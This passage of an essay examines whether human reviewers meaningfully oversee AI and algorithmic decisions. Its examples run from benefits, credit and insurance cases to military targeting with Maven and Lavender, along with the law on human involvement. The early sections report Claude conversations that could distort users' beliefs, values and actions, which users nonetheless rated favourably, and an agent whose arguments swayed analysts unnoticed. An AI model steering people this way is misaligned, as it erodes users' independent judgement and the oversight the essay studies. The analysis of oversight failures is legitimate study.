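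Deferring to a system to avoid responsibility is different from ordinary automation bias. An overseer with automation bias would be glad to learn about an error she had missed, but one who wants to avoid responsibility has a reason not to look for errors. Better information won't help her much, because she can already guess what she would find.

### How common is it outside the laboratory?

Experiments can show that people sometimes defer too much, but not how often they do so in everyday use. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define AI delegation narrowly, as adopting an AI system's output in a decision that matters with little verification, comparison or thought. They find that most research on chatbot advice measures something weaker, such as whether people are willing to ask for it or say they have asked. Under their definition, signing a contract because a chatbot approved it may be delegation,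 but only asking the chatbot about the contract is not.

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could lead people to false beliefs about the world, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions out of line with their values.

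Severe cases were rare. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at around one in 50 to one in 70. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, where some users sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it. A low rate can still affect many people, since even the rarest severe category would produce more than 16,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

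Users also tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. A company that trains its models to win users' approval may therefore unintentionally encourage such conversations. Users' satisfaction is poor evidence of independent judgement, as was the analysts' belief that they had decided for themselves.

The study doesn't show how often officials act as proxies. It covers people who brought their own questions to a chatbot, and many conversations about code or homework involved no important judgement to surrender. It also measures only potential, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. An officer who approves 400 ordinary recommendations without reading them might leave no conversation for the researchers to classify as severe.

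### Ignoring good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion. In several of their experiments, people could earn money by predicting how well business students had done, and had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They seem to have forgiven the human's errors more easily.

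Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that ordinary participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than the ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions relative to their own. As a result, the predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

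These results can be reconciled with the 86% trial because the conditions differed. Dietvorst's participants soon learned the right answer to each forecast, so they could see the model's errors. The analysts had no such feedback on their choices of method, and the benefits officer has none on her approvals. The radiologists could form a view from the X-ray and compare it with an unexplained probability, whereas Claude Code gave the analysts arguments while they were still forming their views. People probably defer too little when they have seen a system fail or already trust their own opinion, and too much when they can't see its failures and it explains itself well. The second situation is more common with current language models, but no single experiment has varied all these conditions.

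Giving people slight control over an algorithm can also turn their aversion to it into deference. In a later paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that how much they could adjust them made little difference. This may help a hospital whose doctors reject an accurate tool. It also suggests that an office could get its staff to accept a system by letting them make changes to its results that are too small to matter.

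A reviewer can accept bad recommendations and reject good ones on the same day. Suppose the benefits officer, worried about approving recommendations automatically, rejects 20 of the day's 400 but can't tell which are wrong. On average, she will catch one of the system's 20 errors and overturn 19 correct decisions. Her override rate will match the system's error rate, but the number of wrong decisions will rise from 20 to 38.

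## Does requiring a human to approve keep the decision human?

Legislators who worry about automated decisions usually require a person to take part in them. Checking that someone signed is much easier than writing a law that makes the signer think, so European and British law has begun to consider how much the person affects the decision, as well as whether a person is involved. In practice, how carefully people review these decisions varies widely. Doctors at an American insurer reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused, while child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania caught many faulty scores that nobody had warned them about.

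### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally have such an effect. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

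The difficulty is the word "solely". Read literally, it means that one click by an employee takes a decision outside the article, and the person affected also loses her right to contest it. The British regulator's older guidance, ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, came close to this reading when it stated that "there must be no human involvement in the decision-making process". The EU's data protection authorities had tried to prevent such evasion in joint guidelines of 2018, which did not count a token gesture as human involvement and said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The benefits officer with 400 files a day has that authority and competence but not the time to use them.

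The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). The case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a consumer is to pay. It assigns each consumer to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the consumer will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about the information, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

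If the court had accepted that defence, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender could not have given her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case pointed out this gap. The lender was much like a proxy, because it had the right to decide but did not know the grounds for the decision.

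The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In effect, the court treated the party with real authority, rather than the one with formal authority, as the decision-maker. It sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law permitted the scoring, as Michalsons explains. In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

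The same reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. If the benefits officers accept nearly every recommendation, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision, despite the officers' signatures. But it is unclear how much they would have to rely on the recommendations to count as drawing "strongly" on them.

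The judgment also does not make anyone read more carefully. A lender can keep following the score if one of the exceptions applies. If the exception is contract or consent, OQ can ask for a human to intervene, but that may be an employee who looks at the same score and agrees with it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training,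 authority and support.

The Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, but making people aware of a bias is a weak remedy. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly failed to notice how far their agent had influenced them, and a general warning about influence might not have helped them spot it in a particular argument. The Act also sets no minimum time per case. It is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

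The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

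Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under these articles, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify what counts.

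The British test is better than counting signatures, because it at least considers whether the benefits officer had a real part in the decision. The same law also made automated decisions easier to justify. Unless a decision relies on sensitive information such as health data, an organisation can generally automate it, provided that it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. These looser rules also give an agency less reason to keep an officer who only pretends to decide.

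### Cigna's doctors

American law already required human review in the case that Hoque cited as theatre. Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna met this requirement. A system called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of those it accepted for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of the company's doctors to refuse.

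Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once, without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine procedures, that most of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that it uses simple code-matching and no AI. It also said patients are not denied care, because the check happens after treatment.

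The company has a point about AI, because PXDX seems to have been little more than a lookup table. The case is therefore evidence about human approval, not advanced software. The reporters also didn't establish how many refusals were wrong, and a mismatch may be a good reason not to pay. The company's reply about care is less convincing, because a patient who has already had the treatment still receives the bill.

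None of this explains what the doctors added. The average could hide some careful reviews, but not many. If the doctors had spent ten minutes on just one claim in every 1,000, those claims would have taken half of the 100 hours. Requiring a doctor to decide put a doctor's name on each refusal but, in almost all cases, produced nothing that resembled a medical opinion.

### Poland's labour offices

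In 2014, Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk at the labour office interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions on subjects such as age, education and readiness to work. The software then assigned a profile, which determined what help the person could receive. People in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding a job, were ineligible for most of the usual training and job offers.

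In Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, the clerk had the final say and could change the profile. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz examined the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Official figures showed that clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 results. The reasons given included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

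A low override rate doesn't by itself prove that clerks failed to check the profiles. A clerk who expected an unfair profile could have adjusted an answer during the interview, which would not have counted as an override. Accurate profiles would also have needed few overrides, but these were probably not accurate enough to explain such a low rate. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later judged profiling ineffective, and many labour offices considered it useless.

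The clerks had met the people concerned and could have changed any individual result, but the challenge to the three categories themselves came from outsiders. Panoptykon campaigned against the system, and the country's human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the government should have used a statute to specify what data it would collect. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

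### Allegheny County's hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the workers who answer the child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether the county should investigate a report. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children over the following months. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

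The county later discovered that some of the scores had been wrong. A fault had fed the software incorrect data, often a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to find out whether the workers had noticed. For each call, the researchers compared the score shown on the screen with the one the software should have produced. They could hardly have run such an experiment deliberately, because it would have put children at risk.

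The workers caught many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. They also seem to have picked the right cases, because after investigation the county offered services to more than half of the underestimated families in this range and only 15% of the rest. Among the cases that should have required a supervisor's approval to drop, workers sent about the same share for investigation however low the displayed score was.

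They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all cases marked for mandatory investigation to be investigated, and 57% of those marked in error. Below the top range of scores, overestimates made no clear difference to their decisions. This imbalance might reflect how each mistake affects the agency. Missing a child in danger may lead to a death and an inquiry, whereas the family bears most of the harm from an unnecessary investigation.

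The tool influenced which cases the workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after it arrived, but among cases that the software marked, or would have marked, as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

This is the best evidence here that a human check can work, but the fault was unusually easy to catch because the software had the wrong data and the workers could see the right data in another system. If the model had instead overestimated how strongly a family's past use of public services signals danger, the records would have been consistent with the score, and a worker would have had to doubt the model's reasoning to catch the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues also count a score as faulty when it differs from the one the model should have shown, but that score could also have been wrong about the family.

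### Why one check worked better than the others

| | What the reviewer could use | What made it hard to disagree | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Medical training, and a patient file that doctors reportedly did not open | Very large batches, with refusal as the prepared answer | 1.2 seconds per refused claim |
| Poland | An interview with the unemployed person | Little time, and fear of supervisors | Fewer than 1 in 100 profiles changed |
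| Allegheny | The call and the county's own records | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores only | Many scores caught when too low, fewer when too high |

These results measure different things. Allegheny is the only case where anyone could compare the reviewers' choices with a list of known errors, so some Polish clerks may have been as alert as the hotline workers but had fewer errors to find. The working conditions still suggest likely explanations for the difference.

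*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) adopts the view that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. All three groups had the formal power to intervene. The Cigna doctors had the expertise but reportedly didn't look at the facts of each case, and their employer saved money when they denied claims. The Polish clerks had more information about the person than the software had, so better information alone would probably not have been enough. They also needed time and managers who would support them when they disagreed with the software.

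The Allegheny workers had independent information and time to look at it. They had also learned to assess calls before the score existed, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think may have mattered. If so, the human check could weaken as those workers retire, much as Hartzog and Silbey fear. The study ends in 2017, so it doesn't show how well people who had only ever worked with the score would have assessed calls.

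The order of the work probably mattered too. A hotline worker had to listen to a caller and decide what to do about a report, with the score as one consideration, whereas a Cigna doctor received a refusal ready to submit. Using advice while making a decision is easier than finding a reason to reopen one that looks finished.

The score in Allegheny came without an explanation. A list of the data behind it might have let a worker notice the false zeros, but she might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. So the explanations many people want from AI systems could make independent checking less likely if workers read them instead of the original evidence.

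Time helps only if reviewers know how to use it. In four small workshops, Faas and colleagues gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some had a better experience when they looked for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops were too few and too small to show which method catches the most errors. But a rule that a human must approve every decision forces reviewers to check every case, the method these participants liked least.

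### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms.

Green's evidence for the first flaw was largely research showing people deferring to wrong advice and rejecting good advice. He also thinks the job itself is unrealistic. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark in the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The arrangement would be odd even without a tight schedule, since agencies often buy an algorithm because their staff are inconsistent or biased, then rely on the same staff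 to correct it.

The second flaw is more serious because it can make an oversight rule worse than no rule. Suppose a city is considering software that wrongly flags many families for benefit fraud. If the software acted alone, councillors would want to know how often it was wrong. Once officials promise that a caseworker will review every flag, the error rate looks less important, and the city buys the software. If the caseworker then misses most of the errors, families are harmed by a system that the city might have rejected without the promise of review. When something goes wrong, the city can blame the caseworker, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice.

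Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the kind of decision involved, and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. He calls this a move from human to institutional oversight. Poland is a fairly good example of why it might help, since institutions, not clerks, ended the profiling.

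The Allegheny case counts against the stronger reading of Green's first claim, because the county's workers performed much of the oversight expected of them. But it fits his proposal well. The county would have had good evidence for its arrangement, but only because its software broke. An agency without such an accident would have to run a trial with deliberate mistakes on old or invented cases. The result would also become outdated as the agency replaced its software and staff.

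The main objection is that Green's burden falls only on the new system. If caseworkers are currently refusing many valid claims, two years of studies and hearings mean two more years of wrong refusals, and nobody has asked the agency to prove that its existing methods work. A fairer rule might require evidence about both. A legislature might also approve a vendor's 300-page evaluation without reading it, making public approval another nominal check. Still, a legislature that makes this decision once has a better chance of making it properly than an officer who makes 400 decisions a day.

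### The moral crumple zone and humanwashing

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she wrote that this arrangement protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

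One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then reduced the cooling water, and early accounts emphasised this error. They were in charge of the reactor but relied on a panel that someone else had designed badly.

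Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She failed at her job, but people are bad at watching a car that usually needs no help, and Uber had chosen to depend on a person doing that.

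A proxy becomes a moral crumple zone only when something goes wrong and people blame her instead of those who designed her job. The Cigna doctors were proxies, or close to it, but the published criticism was mostly of the company.

Wilson and colleagues describe some of the claims institutions make beforehand as "humanwashing". A company humanwashes when it mentions a human in the loop to make a system sound safe, without showing that the person affects anything. The analogy is with "greenwashing", in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are.

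Wilson and colleagues argue that the law has encouraged this. They point to the loophole in the GDPR and to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. That would have rewarded companies for saying that a human was involved. The EU withdrew the proposal in 2025. Wilson and colleagues would also ask anyone who mentions a human in the loop whether that person is training the system or taking part in its decisions, and what evidence there is that the person has any effect.

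These are good questions, but the critique doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. It proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out what people do. Until someone does that research, it would be a mistake to assume that every mention of a human reviewer is a sham. For example, a county that called its hotline workers a safeguard in 2017 would have been right, even if it had no evidence at the time.

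### Does weak review still protect anyone?

Defenders of human review can accept much of this criticism and still want to keep the reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, discusses purposes other than catching errors. A person may also slow a process down, treat the people affected with dignity, or give them someone to hold responsible. On this view, a benefits officer who misses most errors may still be worth having, because a claimant can appeal against her decision and a court can ask her to explain it.

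The Cigna case gives this reply some support. The reporters could calculate the embarrassing figure of 1.2 seconds per claim only because a doctor had to sign each denial and the company kept records of it. A state board can also revoke a doctor's licence, which gives her a reason to refuse to take part. The reply would be stronger with more evidence that doctors had done so.

Appeals are a weaker protection than they appear. In a document the reporters obtained, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a refusal under PXDX. Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, patients with good claims were no more likely to appeal than others, and every good appeal succeeded. Appeals would then correct 1,500 mistakes and leave 28,500. Many of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, so a patient could sensibly pay to avoid the trouble of appealing.

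To appeal a decision, people also need to know what it was based on. OQ could not say what was wrong with her score without knowing what had gone into it. As Ji observes, the debate about oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, not on whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Even someone who can appeal usually has to accept the system's categories. An unemployed Pole might have argued that she belonged in the second profile, but she could hardly have persuaded a clerk that there should not be three profiles.

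Under Article 22, a nominal reviewer can even remove the protection that her defenders value. If her signature means that a decision is no longer "solely" automated, the claimant loses the article's right to contest it and obtain human intervention, and is worse off than if the agency had admitted that the software decided. SCHUFA and the British test reduce this problem if the claimant can prove that the reviewer added nothing. The AI Act avoids it by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a human made the final choice.

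The reply does show that someone should be answerable for each decision and that people should be able to appeal, but neither requires an officer to approve every file. The benefits agency could let its software make the routine decisions, name a senior official who answers for the system's record, and promise a full hearing to anyone whose claim is refused. If the software refused 100 of the day's 400 claims and 20 of those claimants objected, the officer could spend 20 minutes on each objection within her seven hours. She would work from the original file and the claimant's own account, as the hotline workers did. People who were wrongly refused but too ill or discouraged to object would get no help from her, though a 63-second review would not have helped them much either.

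## Do commanders and heads of state still decide when AI sets the pace?

Nobody can reverse a missile strike the way a benefits agency can reverse a wrong refusal on appeal, so any human check has to work before someone approves the strike. AI now helps armed forces choose targets much faster than they used to. Officers formally approved the targets in both Gaza and Iran. Accounts from the two wars suggest that some officers checked very little, but also that their superiors had chosen the pace.

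### From detection to strike

Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to destroying it the "kill chain". According to *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, AI mainly shortens each step and doesn't replace any of them. The best-documented recent example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir. US forces relied on it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its role.

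| Step | What Maven does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications | Decide what to watch and keep the records up to date |
| Analysis | Picks out possible targets and ranks them | Ask whether each target is what the record claims |
| Options | Proposes a unit, a weapon and a line of attack | Choose a proposal or look for another |
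| Approval | Shows the target and the plan on one screen | Authorise the strike, refuse it or refer it upwards |
| Action | Passes on the plan, then reads damage reports and draws up a new list | Decide whether to continue |

Since late 2024, Maven has included Anthropic's model Claude, which commanders can use to rank targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, by importance. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems. Moving a target from one system to another took time, but it probably also gave more people a chance to object.

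US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and planners could have prepared targets beforehand. The military's goals are a better guide. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes a goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports that about 20 people can now do targeting work that once took 2,000. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision, only slightly more than the benefits officer's 63.

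US officials have not published how much time reviewers had during the Iran war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it "exceedingly small" in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Faster analysis could give commanders more time to think. The British Army says AI has cut one kind of battlefield analysis from 72 hours to one hour, Army Technology reports. A commander could use some of the 71 hours saved to question the result, but she may lose that time if her opponent has similar software or her superiors want more targets by the evening. Commanders may also want to use the time saved to act sooner. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

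### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation into Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. According to Utrecht University, he spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak. According to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

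The army denied that a machine was choosing whom to kill. It said the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two sides may disagree partly because one is describing rules and the other practice, since an army can require an independent examination that officers then skip. But they also disagree about the rules, because Abraham's sources said that nobody required a thorough check. Six anonymous officers can't establish how most of their colleagues behaved, and they may have wanted to shift blame to the machine or their superiors. Their accounts still deserve weight because at least one of them was describing his own conduct.

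If officers did check in this way, they controlled the decision in name only. Abraham reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked if that rate held for the whole list. Checking a target's sex could catch the mistake when Lavender had marked a woman, but not when it had marked a man who shared a militant's name.

Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology, argues in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. Abraham's own sources partly support Lindsay. They said that commanders had allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, even a reviewer who examined every file carefully would have approved strikes that killed many civilians. So the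 reviewing officers may have been proxies, but much of the authority lay with the commanders who had decided how many mistakes and civilian deaths to accept.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials.

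The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. Defense One (2026) reports that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. But according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

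US policy requires people to select every target, and nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself. But the people who reviewed the target had the wrong record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that they would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports, citing officials at second hand, that some of Cooper's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which made the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies. If both accounts are right, these staff members were relying on Maven for checks that Palantir thought were the staff's job.

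The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught faulty scores because they could see the correct records in another system. The correct information about the school was also in another system, but apparently nobody who approved the strike looked there. Ten more minutes might have helped them if they had spent the time looking at recent photographs, but probably not if they had only the same file.

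Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people may have missed. The tools could prevent a similar mistake, because software can compare old and new images of 1,000 sites in a day, which a small staff can't do. They might also make officers even more confident that someone else has done the checking.

How much of this was AI's fault is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls that a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, two years before Project Maven began. US forces can therefore make this kind of mistake without AI. But officials also told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault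 had left less time to finalise targets, and that civilian-protection units, which had lost staff, never reviewed the site. AI probably made that demand easier to meet.

These mistakes are also hard to learn from if nobody records what the software contributed. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that after American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said it was impossible to tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. Without that information, nobody can work out how often officers rejected the software's suggestions or whether they were right to.

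*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the early use of Maven in Somalia, where US special forces received it in December 2017. The paper found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and it found no evidence that the system reduced harm. However, the US had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the increase may have had little to do with AI.

The war also raises doubts about decisions at the top. US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. Maven could always generate another target, but it did not assess whether to stop. This is at most a mild form of agenda control. The president could have asked whether to stop at any time and had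 plenty of other advisers, so even if he judged badly, that would not make him a proxy.

### What the official commitments leave open

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". US diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so a person need not approve each target. Deciding when and where to release the weapon may be enough.

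Senior officials normally have to review a new autonomous weapon before anyone develops or uses it, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* presents the waiver as a way for people to take themselves out of the loop. The waiver leaves the requirement for human judgement in place, but it removes one of the main ways of enforcing it.

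A bigger gap is that the directive governs weapons, while Maven and Claude give information and plans to the people who use weapons. A missile that goes where an officer sent it may satisfy the directive, even if software proposed the target and the officer had only a minute to consider it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) adds that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike seriously harms civilians.

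In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out letting a machine launch nuclear missiles by itself, but it is not a treaty, and neither country can verify that the other is keeping to it.

It is also unclear what counts as the decision. Suppose an AI warning system reports a 97% probability that missiles are incoming, and the president has six minutes to respond. She can refuse to retaliate, so a human controls the decision, but she has no way to check the figure. In 1983, Petrov doubted his computer's warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve far more. A president who saw only "97%" could not reason this way.

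The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" should cover early warning, but the human might only pass the warning on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the US and China may share an interest in agreeing on human involvement in early warning. Such an agreement would help more if it gave the people involved a separate source of information.

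AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch. It describes arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines as greater dangers, any of which could make a human leader more likely to go to war. If that is right, the 2024 statement forbids something that governments were unlikely to do anyway.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

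In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered agencies to phase out the company's products within six months. On 4 March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time the government had done this to an American company, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. Anthropic filed two federal lawsuits, and the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

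When the official rule is as vague as "appropriate levels", a supplier's contract may be one of the few firm limits on removing people from the process. But voters can't remove a company's management as they can a government, so it is uncomfortable for a company to decide which lawful military operations may go ahead.

The dispute was about machines that act without human approval, so it had little bearing on officers who approve too readily. Under Anthropic's two restrictions, Claude could still have ranked 1,000 targets for officers to approve in a hurry.

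The dispute also showed how hard it can be to stop using a system. The military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran after Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). According to Money.bg, the Pentagon acknowledged that it depended on the system too heavily to give it up mid-war. An army can't give up its fuel supplier mid-war either, so this dependence doesn't mean that Claude was making the decisions. But a commander who comes to distrust a system's recommendations may still need them to keep up the pace her superiors expect.

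### What war games can show

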